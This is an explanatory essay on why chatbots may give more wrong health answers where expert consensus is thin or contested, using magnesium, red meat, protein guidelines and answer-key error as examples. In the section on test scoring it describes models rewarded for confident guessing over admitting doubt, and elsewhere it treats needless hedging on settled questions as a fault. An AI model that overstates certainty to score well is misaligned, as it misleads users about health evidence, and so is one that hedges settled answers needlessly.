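# Language model errors where expert consensus is thin or contested

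## The claim and the argument behind it

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, how a passage is likely to continue. People now ask chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, about diet, exercise, symptoms and medicines. Some of the answers are wrong, more often on some subjects than others. In one audit of five chatbots, answers were best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026). One proposed explanation is that models err more often where expert agreement is weak.

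"Will magnesium help me sleep?" is a typical question where the evidence is weak. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, lists it among the ordinary things people ask a chatbot in private. Specialists can say little in reply. The physician who advises readers in Cleveland Clinic's *Does Magnesium Help You Sleep Better?* (2026) calls the evidence "thin" and most of the studies small. Mah and Pitre (2021), in *Oral magnesium supplementation for insomnia in older adults*, found only three trials, with 151 participants in total, and graded the evidence low or very low, though they allowed that the trials may support trying magnesium because it is cheap. Newer results are mixed. Schuster, Cycelskij and colleagues (2025), in *Magnesium Bisglycinate Supplementation in Healthy Adults Reporting Poor Sleep*, reported a larger drop in insomnia scores on magnesium than on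 placebo among 155 adults, while an observational study, *Magnesium supplements, sleep quality, and nocturnal leg cramps*, found no link between the supplements and sleep.

A careful chatbot would reply that magnesium may help some people sleep a little better, but that nobody yet knows how much. A flat "yes" or "no" would go beyond the evidence. Popular writing is often bolder than the specialists. Popular Science's *The real science behind this viral magnesium sleep hack* says there is "solid evidence" for one form of the supplement, magnesium threonate. *In the News*, from the US National Institutes of Health's centre for complementary medicine (NCCIH), notes that magnesium became popular on social media as an ingredient of a "sleepy girl mocktail", but concludes that there is too little rigorous research to tell whether the supplements work.

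McNeil comes close to stating the general claim in full, saying that answers get worse where a field's research is patchy and the online conversation is loud. McNeil founded Metafact, a venture meant to help people weigh health evidence, and so has a business interest in the claim. Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science writing in ScienceAlert, likewise describes the chatbots' weakest subjects as having a lot of conflicting online advice and little rigorous evidence. Both versions combine two conditions that don't always occur together. Experts agree about vaccines, for example, while the public argues loudly, and an obscure plant extract may have neither studies nor enthusiasts. The claim is most plausible where both conditions hold, as they do for magnesium.

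"Weak agreement" also covers two situations. Expert consensus, meaning broad agreement among the people who study a question, can be thin because few people have studied the question, or contested because many have studied it and still disagree.

### How a model learns what to write

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a training corpus, a very large body of writing. Eickhoff points out that the corpus includes Reddit threads, wellness blogs and social media arguments as well as peer-reviewed papers. Given the beginning of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next more probable. Repeating this across the corpus produces a model that can continue almost any kind of text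 in a fitting way.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as learning the distribution of language in the corpus. The usual measure of success is cross-entropy, where lower is better. It is the average of −log *q* over passages in the corpus, where *q* is the probability the model assigned to the passage.

A small invented case shows what this penalty rewards. Suppose that 100 passages in a corpus take up the question whether magnesium helps people sleep, that 80 of them amount to "yes", and that 20 amount to "no" or "unclear". If the model gives "yes" a probability of *q*, its average penalty is

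−0.8 log *q* − 0.2 log(1 − *q*).

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 at *q* = 0.5 and falls to its minimum, 0.50, at *q* = 0.8, the share of passages that endorse the claim. Suppose a careful reader of the trials would give "yes" a probability of only 0.2. A model that did the same would have a penalty of 1.33, far higher than the 0.50 for a model that matched the share of passages. The trials affect the penalty only through the passages that report them, and a passage by someone who has read every trial counts no more than one by someone who sells the capsules.

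Real corpora are less tidy, and a model generalises from related passages rather than keeping a tally for each question. This matters most when few passages address the question directly. McNeil complains that models then fill the gap with whatever related material there is. For magnesium there is a lot, including descriptions of its role in regulating the chemical messengers involved in relaxation. A model can use this material to make a fluent and plausible case for the supplement without a single good trial of its effect on sleep.

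Post-training, the second stage, turns this predictor of text into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers written by people or other models. They also collect ratings, typically by showing a rater two answers to the same question and asking which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones raters prefer. For some tasks, a program scores the model's answer instead by comparing it with a reference answer that the test treats as correct.

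Neither pretraining nor post-training checks a statement against the world. Pretraining compares the model's predictions with what somebody wrote, and post-training compares its answers with what a rater believes or with a test's answer key. If those people are right, the model moves towards the truth, but only by matching what they wrote or believed. Many chatbots can also search the web while they answer, which gives them more recent text, but someone or something still has to judge that text.

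### The argument in three premises

The case for expecting more errors where agreement is weak runs as follows.

1. A model tends to reproduce the balance of claims in its training corpus.
2. Where expert consensus is thin or a question is contested, that balance departs furthest from the best evidence.
3. Post-training does not repair the departure, because those who grade the answers lack reliable reference answers for such questions.

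Therefore errors are most frequent on questions where expert consensus is thin or contested.

The premise about reproduction is largely accepted. *Trust, truth and transparency*, an article on AI-generated surgical information, says that models reproduce statistical patterns in text, so their output is only as reliable as the data behind it. Kalai and colleagues call the same idea "garbage in, garbage out". They regard it as self-evident and, instead of treating it formally, cite earlier experiments in which models repeated errors from their training data. "Tends to" still leaves much open, because a model's prediction depends on the wording of the prompt. A question in the style of a forum post may draw on a different part of the corpus from one in the style of a medical journal, so "the balance of claims" need not mean the balance across the whole corpus.

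Kalai and colleagues mostly prove results about a different source of error. Some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn, so a model would make mistakes about them even if its corpus contained no false statements. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. These wrong answers vary between attempts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. A corpus with a skewed balance should instead produce the same wrong answer repeatedly, because many documents contain it. The three-premise argument is about these repeated errors. It doesn't cover errors about an obscure extract that nobody writes about, which are of the same kind as the birthday errors.

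The argument depends mostly on its second premise. The reasoning is that on a settled question, textbooks, guidelines, encyclopedias and news reports all repeat one finding, so most of the text roughly matches the evidence even if a noisy minority disagrees. Where specialists have little to report, few people write that the answer is unknown, and the text comes instead from sellers, enthusiasts and people with personal stories. In *When AI gets health questions wrong*, Jeukendrup, a sports nutrition researcher and co-author of the chatbot audit, describes nutrition and athletic performance as already saturated with commercial claims, oversimplified messages and pseudoscience. That is an informed impression, but the premise is about quantities. Testing it requires counting, for each question, how many documents endorse a claim and comparing that count with what the best reviews support.

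The argument could fail in either direction. Popular text may be just as lopsided on some questions that experts settled long ago, in which case weak expert agreement doesn't distinguish the bad cases. Or the text on an unsettled question may be suitably mixed, with believers and sceptics in roughly the proportions that the evidence deserves. A high error rate in a field with patchy research, such as nutrition, also does not by itself show a high error rate on unsettled questions. Nutrition contains settled questions too, and BMJ Group describes the audit's questions as having clear, evidence-based answers.

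Kalai and colleagues report that post-training reduces some errors that models pick up from the corpus, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This fits the third premise, despite appearing to contradict it. Raters and test authors know that the moon landings happened, so they can mark down an answer that denies them. A rater who compares two answers about magnesium has no reliable reference answer. If one answer is warm and definite and explains how the mineral calms the nerves, while the other is hedged, the rater may well choose on tone.

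Most tests award points in a way that makes this worse. Under the common scheme, a correct answer gets one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero. A model that gives its best guess a 30 per cent chance of being right can expect 0.3 points from guessing and zero from admitting doubt, so guessing has the higher expected score at any level of confidence above zero. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) makes a related criticism of tests of scientific reasoning, most of which score only the correct label and leave no way to decline or express uncertainty. If the answer key has "yes" for magnesium and sleep, the careful reply gets no credit.

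This premise also has a weakness, because a reference answer does not have to be "yes" or "no". Reviewers such as Mah and Pitre grade the certainty of the evidence, and a test developer could make "the evidence is too weak to say" the correct reply, which even right-or-wrong scoring could reward. For reviewed questions, the problem may be that developers do not use existing reference answers. The premise is stronger for questions that nobody has reviewed, and for contested ones, where two competent reviewers might write different reference answers.

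### Rival explanations

If audits keep finding more wrong answers about supplements than about vaccines, the balance of the training corpus may not be the reason. Reference answers may be worse in fields where little is settled, so that graders mark good replies as errors. Models may weigh evidence badly regardless of what they were trained on, which would cause few errors on settled questions because they can repeat the accepted conclusion. The test questions in unsettled fields may also be harder. These explanations and the main argument could all be true at once, so the useful question is how much of the gap each accounts for.

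Bad reference answers are the easiest to check for. New specialists who have not seen the original marks could write their own reference answers and grade the replies again. If the excess of errors in nutrition disappears when only the questions these specialists agree on are counted, the grading was largely at fault. If the corpus is to blame, the excess should remain, and the wrong answers should tend to match what most popular documents endorse, a pattern that faulty reference answers give no reason to expect.

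Poor weighing of evidence is harder to separate from the influence of the corpus. The auditors themselves mix the two explanations, since BMJ Group reports them saying both that chatbots predict likely word sequences from patterns in their training data and that they do not weigh evidence. To help separate the two, a researcher could give a model summaries of three small, flawed trials of an invented compound, which the corpus would not mention, and then give it the same summaries with the compound's name changed to "magnesium". If the model overrates the trials equally in both cases, it is bad at weighing evidence, and the corpus has little to do with the error. If it overrates the trials only when they are about magnesium, the difference must come from what it had already learned about magnesium.

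The gap between fields could reflect the difficulty of the questions. The audit used questions designed to push chatbots towards misinformation, and they may not have pushed equally hard in every field. Open-ended questions also drew far more bad answers than closed ones. A fair comparison would give every field the same mix of open and closed questions and the same amount of leading language, and would match the questions on an outside measure of difficulty, such as how often general practitioners get them right. If the gap then closes, difficulty was the cause. Questions that are merely hard should also produce assorted errors that differ from one model to the next, whereas skewed training text should lead models from different companies to the same wrong answer, because their corpora draw on much of the same public writing.

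## Kinds of expert agreement, and why nutrition and fitness have little of it

To test these explanations, a researcher first has to record how much experts agree on each individual question in an audit, because agreement varies within a field. For example, sports scientists are fairly sure that creatine, a popular muscle-building supplement, adds strength when people also lift weights, but they are much less sure that it improves memory.

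Many questions are settled, with little public argument. On others, such as magnesium and sleep, consensus is thin, and some, such as the health effects of red meat, are contested. A question can also be settled among experts but publicly disputed. For example, experts agree that vaccines do not cause autism, but a large share of popular content suggests otherwise.

A model that hedged every reply would do well on magnesium, but it would be too vague on red meat, where a good answer gives the main positions and the reasons behind them. It would do badly on vaccines, where a good answer states the experts' conclusion plainly, because presenting the two camps as equals would be false balance.

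Grouping questions that have thin expert consensus with questions that are settled but publicly disputed can mislead. Suppose that chatbots get one of ten nutrition questions wrong in the first group and seven of ten in the second. Nearly all the errors then concern questions on which experts agree, so prominent popular content is a more likely cause than weak expert agreement. But a reader who saw only the overall error rate of 40 per cent, in a field known for patchy research, could take it as support for the idea that errors follow weak agreement.

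Where consensus is thin, specialists can still agree about the state of the evidence. Most would accept that the magnesium trials are too few and too small to settle anything, even though they can't say how large the effect is. On a contested question, they may disagree about the state of the evidence as well.

### How reviewers grade evidence

Most systematic reviewers, who gather and combine all the studies on a question, rate the evidence with a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which has four levels of certainty. In the GRADE handbook, high certainty means that reviewers are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate. At moderate certainty the true effect is probably close to the estimate, at low certainty it may be substantially different, and at very low certainty it is probably substantially different.

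1. They choose an outcome, such as heart attacks, and consider all the studies of that outcome together. The same studies can earn a high grade for one outcome and a low grade for another.
2. They set a starting level. Randomised trials, in which researchers assign people to a treatment by chance, start at high. Observational studies, in which researchers only record what people do, start at low.
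3. They look for five problems, each of which can lower the grade by one or two levels: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, unexplained conflict between results, indirect evidence (from rats, say, or from cholesterol readings instead of heart attacks), imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished.
4. They look for reasons to raise the grade of observational studies. A very large effect is one, and a dose-response gradient, where more exposure goes with more effect, is another. The handbook adds a third, for cases where the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

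Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, a simplified version of the system, give thresholds for "very large" in terms of relative risk, the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. Reviewers consider raising the grade by one level if the relative risk is above 2 or below 0.5, and by two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2, because unmeasured differences between groups rarely produce ratios that extreme. In their example, observational studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high among babies who slept on their fronts as among those who slept on their backs, which is enough to raise the grade by one level.

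"Low certainty" therefore means that the true effect could be larger than the estimate, smaller, or absent. A low grade doesn't show that a claim is false, and an estimate of no effect can get one too. If there is low-certainty evidence that turmeric eases knee pain, a reader who concludes that turmeric doesn't work has gone beyond the evidence, and so has a company that advertises it as a proven remedy. Experts can still give advice based on low-certainty evidence. Under *Core GRADE 7*, which covers how to get from evidence to recommendations, such evidence usually leads to a conditional recommendation, one that depends on what the person values.

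Grading evidence under GRADE takes judgement. The handbook describes a case with three minor doubts in which one reviewer could reasonably rate the certainty as high and another as moderate. GRADE also doesn't count expert opinion as a category of evidence, so even unanimous agreement among experts cannot raise a grade. The certainty grade for a claim can therefore differ from the level of expert agreement about it, particularly if experts think the rules suit their field badly, as many nutrition researchers do.

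### Why studies of diet and exercise give weak evidence

A study would settle most arguments about diet if it randomly assigned thousands of people to eat a food or avoid it and followed them until enough of them fell ill. Christopher Gardner, a nutrition researcher at Stanford, says in OPB's *Too much red meat is linked to a 50% increase* (2023) that such studies "will never be conducted". They would cost too much, diseases such as type 2 diabetes can take decades to develop, and few volunteers would keep to an assigned diet for that long.

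Researchers mostly fall back on cohort studies, which ask large groups of people what they eat and then track their health. The answers are unreliable, basically because people don't remember, according to the paediatrician Aaron Carroll in *Backlash Over Meat Dietary Recommendations Raises Questions About Corporate Ties* (Rubin, 2020). Random memory lapses tend to make a real association between diet and health harder to detect. Errors can also create a false association if, for example, heavier people are more likely to under-report snacks.

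Even perfect diet records would not remove confounding, where something else about the people who eat a food explains their health. Guyatt and colleagues describe several studies in which people who drank coffee had more pancreatic cancer, and the risk rose with the amount they drank. The cause was smoking, because people who smoked more also drank more coffee. Statisticians can adjust for smoking once they know to measure it, but diet is also linked to income, exercise, sleep and much else that nobody measures well.

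Shorter trials avoid some of these difficulties but have others. They usually measure something that changes quickly, such as cholesterol, and improving it often doesn't improve health as expected. Participants know what they are eating. They also replace whatever they give up, so the result depends on the replacement. For example, Qian, Riddle and colleagues (2020) write in *Red and Processed Meats and Health Risks* that replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat lowers the risk of coronary heart disease, but replacing it with carbohydrate does not.

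Exercise trials are also often small, because supervised training is expensive. Many compare groups of ten or so people over a few weeks. With ten people in each of two groups, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.94 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individuals vary). If the true benefit of a training method is half a standard deviation, such a trial has less than a one in five chance of detecting it. The trials that do detect it will show a benefit nearly twice the true size, or more. A literature made up of small trials can therefore contain many impressive results that exaggerate the benefits of training.

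Industry funding adds to the exaggeration when companies publish only the results they like. The clearest figures come from medicines, because US drug companies have to register their trials with the regulator. Guyatt and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials, of which the regulator judged 38 positive. All but one of those 38 were published. Among the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if positive. Supplement makers leave no comparable record, so reviewers have to guess what went unpublished. Guyatt and colleagues advise suspicion when all the trials are small and industry-funded, as with 11 trials of flavonoids (plant compounds) for haemorrhoids, the largest of which had 234 participants.

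US law gives supplement companies little reason to run large trials. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, a company can sell a supplement without first proving to the regulator that it works. It may not claim that the supplement treats a disease, but it may print that a capsule "supports joint health" if it has some evidence for the statement and adds a disclaimer. A drug company must run large trials before it can sell a drug. A supplement company is already selling its product, so for it a large trial mainly adds the risk of finding that the product doesn't work.

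For *Is everything we eat associated with cancer?* (2013), Schoenfeld and Ioannidis picked 50 common ingredients from random recipes in a cookbook and searched for recent studies linking each one to cancer. They found at least one such study for 40 of the ingredients. The other ten included vanilla, thyme and terrapin, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Are all foods linked to cancer?* (2012), though Schoenfeld and Ioannidis cautioned that their search was not exhaustive.

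*Is everything we eat associated with cancer?* examined 264 assessments from single studies. In 103 of them the researchers concluded that the food raised the risk of cancer, and in 88 that it lowered the risk. Yet three-quarters of the risk estimates had weak statistical support or none. Among the studies that reported an effect, the median relative risk was 2.20 for harmful foods and 0.52 for protective ones. Only 13 of 36 meta-analyses, which pool many studies, found any effect, and the median relative risk in the meta-analyses was 0.96. Harmful and protective foods would cancel out in that median, but half of the pooled estimates lay between 0.85 and 1.10, so the large effects in single studies had mostly disappeared. A single study about a food and cancer is thus a poor guide to what the whole literature supports, even when its authors report it accurately.

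### The red meat dispute

In October 2019 NutriRECS, a group that applies GRADE to nutrition, published advice that contradicted most existing guidelines. Johnston, Zeraatkar and colleagues (2019), in *Unprocessed Red Meat and Processed Meat Consumption*, suggested that adults keep eating both kinds of meat at current levels. They labelled this a weak recommendation based on low-certainty evidence. The panel of 14, which included three members of the public, voted 11 to 3 for it, and the dissenters favoured a weak recommendation to eat less.

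The panel drew on five new systematic reviews. Twelve randomised trials with 54,000 participants suggested that eating less red meat has little or no effect, with low to very low certainty. Cohort studies of millions of people did find lower risks among those who ate less. Eating three fewer servings of unprocessed red meat a week was associated with about 6 fewer cases of type 2 diabetes per 1,000 people over roughly 11 years, and about 7 fewer cancer deaths per 1,000 over a lifetime. The panel doubted that meat was the cause, because the differences were larger in studies of whole dietary patterns than in studies of meat itself, and it would have expected the opposite if meat were responsible. It also judged from surveys and interviews that most meat eaters would not change their diet for such a small and uncertain benefit. It did not consider the environment or animal welfare.

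Qian and colleagues, who include Frank Hu, head of nutrition at Harvard's school of public health, objected mainly to the use of GRADE. They argue that its developers had drug trials in mind and that, because it starts every cohort study at a low rating, it will give most nutrition research a low grade however consistent the findings are. They prefer NutriGRADE, a modified version that gives cohort studies more credit. Reviewers using it rated the evidence linking red and processed meat to type 2 diabetes as high quality, and the evidence on mortality as moderate. Qian and colleagues also criticise the panel's reliance on the Women's Health Initiative, a large US trial of a low-fat diet. After three years, the two groups differed by only 1.4 servings of meat a week, less than half the cut the panel was considering.

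The two sides were largely looking at the same numbers. For processed meat and diabetes, Qian and colleagues cite a relative risk of 0.78 from NutriRECS's own analysis and call the association robust. Johnston and colleagues report it as 12 fewer cases per 1,000 people, with very low certainty. Together the figures imply a starting risk of about 55 in 1,000, which falls to about 43. NutriRECS had chosen to advise individuals, and one person might reasonably ignore a difference of that size. It would matter to a public health researcher, because among ten million people it would amount to 120,000 cases if the meat is really the cause.

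The figures also show why the choice of grading system matters so much. GRADE reviewers consider raising a grade for a large effect when the relative risk is as low as 0.5. A relative risk of 0.78 is far from that, and few foods could plausibly have an effect that large. The remaining reason to raise the grade is the dose-response gradient. Johnston and colleagues declined to do so because confounding might explain the gradient, as it did for coffee. Qian and colleagues think they should have, since trials of risk factors such as cholesterol point the same way.

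The critics are persuasive about the trials, and Johnston and colleagues concede that small differences in meat intake limited what the trials could show. The case for calling the cohort evidence "high quality" is weaker. Nobody can run a better study, which explains why stronger evidence is missing but does not make the cohort evidence any stronger. *Health effects associated with consumption of unprocessed red meat* (2022) used a third grading system, which rates evidence from one star to five, and its result was closer to NutriRECS's on this point. It found only weak evidence of links to diabetes, heart disease and some cancers. How to grade observational studies is unsettled outside nutrition too. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, from Australia's medical research council (NHMRC), describes their place in public health grading as a subject of continuing discussion.

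Rubin reports that Hu, his Harvard colleague Walter Willett and ten others asked the journal to retract the papers before they had appeared. Johnston had failed to disclose a research grant from an agricultural agency at Texas A&M University, and the journal issued a correction. The critics' organisation, the True Health Initiative, had partners that sell meat substitutes. John Sievenpiper, who signed the retraction request, had co-written one of the NutriRECS reviews. He told the editor that he stood by his review's conclusions but disagreed with the guideline. His position was consistent, because people can accept the same summary of evidence and still disagree about what to recommend.

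### The 2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines

A test author who can't judge such disputes might rely on official advice. In the United States that became harder in January 2026, when the health and agriculture departments published the *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*. The new edition recommends that adults eat 1.2 to 1.6 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight a day, which is 84 to 112 grams for someone who weighs 70 kilograms. BeverageDaily's *How the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines are shifting America’s plate* (2026) gives 56 grams for the previous edition. BeverageDaily also reports that the new edition suggests animal protein at every meal, but the document recommends protein foods at every meal and lists beans, nuts and soy alongside meat and eggs.

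The new edition recommends three servings of full-fat dairy a day and allows butter and beef tallow as cooking fats after olive oil. But it keeps the old limit on saturated fat of 10 per cent of daily calories, or about 22 grams on a 2,000-calorie diet. Three cups of whole milk contain about 14 grams and a tablespoon of butter about 7, which leaves roughly one gram for the day's meat, eggs and oil. Stanford Medicine's *2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines* calls the advice on saturated fat inconsistent and says the protein targets are hard to meet within the limit.

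The Nutrition Source's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030*, from Harvard, credits the new guidelines with a stronger stance on added sugar and highly processed food. Experts disagree most over meat and dairy. In Harvard Chan School's *Despite new dietary guidelines, experts encourage limiting red meat, full-fat dairy*, Willett suggests one serving of red meat a week and one of dairy a day. Critics also complain that the final text departs sharply from the recommendations of the government's own scientific advisory committee, according to Nutrition Insight's *US dietary guidelines overhaul sparks debate over saturated fat and protein*. The USDA defends the new edition as a return to scientific integrity and, in the same announcement, presents it as support for farmers and ranchers.

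The federal document and one of the best-known researchers in the field therefore give different answers to "How many servings of dairy should an adult have a day?" On fats, the Guidelines call for more high-quality research into which types are best for long-term health, whereas Qian and colleagues regard the advantage of polyunsaturated over saturated fat as well supported. An official guideline is good evidence of consensus only when its writers follow the experts they consult. The next section discusses whether a model should be judged by the guideline or by the experts when they differ.

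### Sorting some test cases

The table sorts six claims that people commonly put to chatbots. Most of the placements depend on the exact wording.

| Claim | State of expert agreement |
|---|---|
| Creatine increases strength | Settled (yes) |
| Creatine damages healthy kidneys | Settled (no), but publicly disputed |
| Seed oils cause inflammation | Mostly settled (no), but publicly disputed |
| Turmeric relieves joint pain | Thin |
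| Stretching before exercise prevents injury | Contested |
| Vaccines cause autism | Settled (no), but publicly disputed |

Many trials support creatine for strength, but a large share of the participants were young men, and experts agree less about its effects in women and older people. Some people worry about kidney damage because the body turns creatine into creatinine, which doctors measure to estimate kidney function. A supplement can therefore make a blood test look worse without harming the kidneys. Trials in healthy people have not found harm at normal doses, but few lasted for years and few included people with kidney disease, so they give only weak support to the broader claim that creatine is safe for everyone indefinitely.

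Seed oils such as soybean and sunflower oil are rich in linoleic acid, a polyunsaturated fat that the body can turn into substances that promote inflammation, so the worry about them is reasonable in theory. But when researchers have fed people more linoleic acid, markers of inflammation in the blood have generally not risen. A sceptic could fairly object, under GRADE, that blood markers are indirect evidence. The related claim that these oils protect the heart is closer to contested. Qian and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of eight trials in its favour, while later re-analyses of two old trials found no benefit. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., one of the two secretaries who signed the new Guidelines, has publicly attacked seed oils, but the Guidelines don't mention them.

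The evidence on turmeric is hard to call "thin" if the word refers only to the number of studies. Researchers have run dozens of trials of turmeric extracts for arthritic knees, and most report some relief. But most of the trials are small and short, and companies that sell the extracts paid for some of them. Specialists who discount such trials consider the evidence thin, but others accept them and find it promising. If enough specialists took the second view, the question would become contested.

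Whether stretching prevents injuries depends on the type of injury. Large trials among army recruits found that stretching before exercise made little or no difference to injuries overall, and experts are close to agreement on this. However, some studies suggest that stretching reduces muscle strains. Warm-up programmes that combine stretching with strength and balance exercises also prevent injuries, but nobody can attribute the benefit to the stretching in particular.

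Vaccines and autism should be the easiest case to sort, since studies of very large numbers of children in several countries have found no link. But in November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rewrote its web page on the subject to say that studies had not ruled one out, and medical societies objected. The change does not affect the sorting if consensus means agreement among the people who study a question, but a test author who relied on official web pages would now have to move the question to another row.

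## What counts as a wrong answer when experts disagree

Suppose a healthy 70-kilogram office worker who rarely exercises asks a chatbot, "Do I need more than 56 grams of protein a day?" The new US Dietary Guidelines imply yes, since they recommend 84 to 112 grams for someone of that weight. Most nutrition scientists would probably say no, although some think the 56-gram figure is too low for older people. That figure comes from an allowance that a US National Academies panel set high enough to meet the needs of nearly all healthy adults.

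A reviewer who went only by the studies might give a third answer, that 56 grams is enough to prevent deficiency and nobody knows whether more would help. The allowance rests mainly on short experiments that measured how much protein people must eat to replace what their bodies lose. Many trials of higher intakes enrolled people who were lifting weights or dieting, and there is little long-term evidence on whether inactive adults become healthier on 100 grams than on 56.

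Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, promotes Realfood.gov, a government site where the chatbot Grok answers questions about diet. Case Western Reserve University's *Nutrition's Lindsay Malone discusses misleading nutrition information given by AI tool* (2026) summarises a Wired article. According to the article's headline, Kennedy wants Americans to eat more protein and his own website contradicts him. Malone, a dietitian, told Wired that Grok can give inconsistent or misleading advice that sometimes contradicts the new dietary guidelines. If Grok gave the older figure for protein, its answer was wrong by the standard of official guidance but not by that of expert consensus.

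### Three standards for a correct answer

Official guidance is the easiest standard to apply because it is public, dated and usually specific, so anyone can check the grading. Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) compared chatbots' replies with the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on screening and prevention. *Evaluating Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enhancement for Delivering Guideline-Adherent Nutrition* (Parameswaran, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) used guidelines on diet and heart disease in the same way. Guidance can also deal with weak evidence. The Task Force has a separate rating for it, which it gave in 2022 to multivitamins for preventing heart disease and cancer.

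Guidelines recommend actions, so they depend on judgements about cost, convenience and what people will put up with, as well as on facts. Governments can also rewrite them. A chatbot that gave the office worker the same reply every day in January 2026 would have gone from right to wrong on the day the new edition came out, with no new study in between. Guidance also differs between countries. The British figure of 0.75 grams per kilogram is about 53 grams for the same person.

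Expert consensus is harder for a government to change, and it draws on knowledge that no single reader of the literature has, such as which laboratories do careful work and which promising ideas failed without anyone publishing the failure. It is a very good standard on settled questions, but it is hard to establish on others because nobody surveys nutrition scientists on most of the things people ask chatbots. In practice, a test author asks two or three specialists, and the answer key depends on which ones. For example, Harvard epidemiologists and the developers of GRADE would write different answer keys on red meat.

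Experts can also agree and be wrong. Around 2000, paediatric bodies in the United States and Britain advised against giving peanuts to children at high risk of allergy before age three. In a randomised trial published in 2015, feeding peanut to such infants early cut peanut allergy by about four-fifths. A model that had questioned the advice in 2001 would have lost marks under either of the first two standards.

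The office worker wants to know what is true and how sure anyone can be, and the best reading of the evidence comes closest to answering that. Under this standard, "low certainty" can be the correct answer, and a model can be right before the experts are. But competent reviewers graded the red meat studies differently, so unless a test author names a grading system in advance, "the best reading" may be only the author's own opinion.

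For factual questions, such as whether magnesium improves sleep, the evidence standard still seems the best choice if a recent systematic review exists and the author says which one the answer key follows. Without such a review, a panel of specialists is a reasonable substitute. Official guidance is a suitable key mainly for questions about the guidance itself. A good reply can often satisfy all three standards by saying where each claim comes from. Unless the test demands a single number, the chatbot could answer correctly by telling the office worker that federal guidelines now recommend 84 to 112 grams, that the older allowance of 56 grams covers almost everyone's basic needs, and that there is little evidence on whether inactive adults benefit from more.

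### Four faults

An answer can be marked "wrong" for four different faults, the plainest of which is a false claim. Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) reports that The Guardian found an AI-written Google search summary that advised people with pancreatic cancer against eating fatty food. Specialists normally recommend the reverse, and they warned that patients who followed the summary might be more likely to die.

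Google's response to the investigation shows how evaluators can judge the same answer by different standards. In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*, the company said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many of them the information was "not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. But a reputable site can support a statement that is wrong for a particular patient. For example, advice about fat that is sound for most people can be dangerous for someone who is losing weight because of pancreatic cancer.

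False certainty is a flat answer to a question that the evidence leaves open, such as "Yes, magnesium will help you sleep." A reply can lean towards one side without this fault if it makes the doubt clear. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) studies how models answer when they receive two contradictory documents. An automated judge sorts the replies into three groups: those that pick a side without mentioning the conflict, which are falsely certain in the sense used here; those that mention it and then lean one way; and those that mention it and leave the matter open.

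The other two faults occur on settled questions. One is false balance, as when a reply gives equal weight to "two schools of thought" on whether vaccines cause autism. The other is needless hedging, in which a reply offers no rival view but qualifies a settled conclusion so heavily that the reader can't tell it is settled. Johnson and Gaissmaier found that chatbots departed from the Task Force's recommendations mainly by avoiding definite statements, so their results are not a count of misinformation. They also found that newer models agreed with the Task Force much more often.

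Errors can seem to be concentrated where experts disagree only because of which faults an auditor counts. A model might never hedge and give the right answer wherever experts have one. It would make no errors on settled questions but would be falsely certain on every question with thin consensus. A second model might know exactly as much but hedge every answer, which is a fault on every settled question but not on the others. An auditor who counts only false certainty would find that the first model fails where consensus is thin and that the second never fails. To compare fields fairly, an auditor needs to count the two faults separately.

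### What a poor answer key does to the score

Even an audit that counts only false claims can go wrong if its answer key is less reliable in some fields than in others. Let *a* be the share of yes-or-no questions that a model answers correctly, and let *k* be the share on which the key is correct. The model gets a mark when it and the key are both right, and also when they are both wrong, because on a yes-or-no question two wrong answers are the same answer. If the model's errors are independent of the key's, its expected score is

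*ak* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*).

The table applies this to a model that is right 90 per cent of the time in each of two fields. The answer key is right on 98 per cent of questions in one field and 80 per cent in the other.

| Out of 100 questions | Key 98% right | Key 80% right |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, key right (marked right) | 88.2 | 72 |
| Model wrong, key wrong (marked right) | 0.2 | 2 |
| Model right, key wrong (marked wrong) | 1.8 | 18 |
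| Model wrong, key right (marked wrong) | 9.8 | 8 |
| **Score** | **88.4** | **74** |

The model is equally accurate in both fields, but its apparent error rate is 11.6 per cent in the field with the better answer key and 26 per cent in the other. In the second field, 18 of every 26 replies marked wrong are correct. If answer keys are good for vaccines and poor for supplements, an audit would therefore find the expected higher error rate for supplements even if the training corpus did not cause it.

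This artefact is larger for better models, because the difference between the two scores is (2*a* − 1) times the difference in the quality of the keys. For the model in the table, that is 0.8 × 18, or 14.4 points. A model that was always right would score 98 in one field and 80 in the other, and the 18-point gap would come entirely from the keys.

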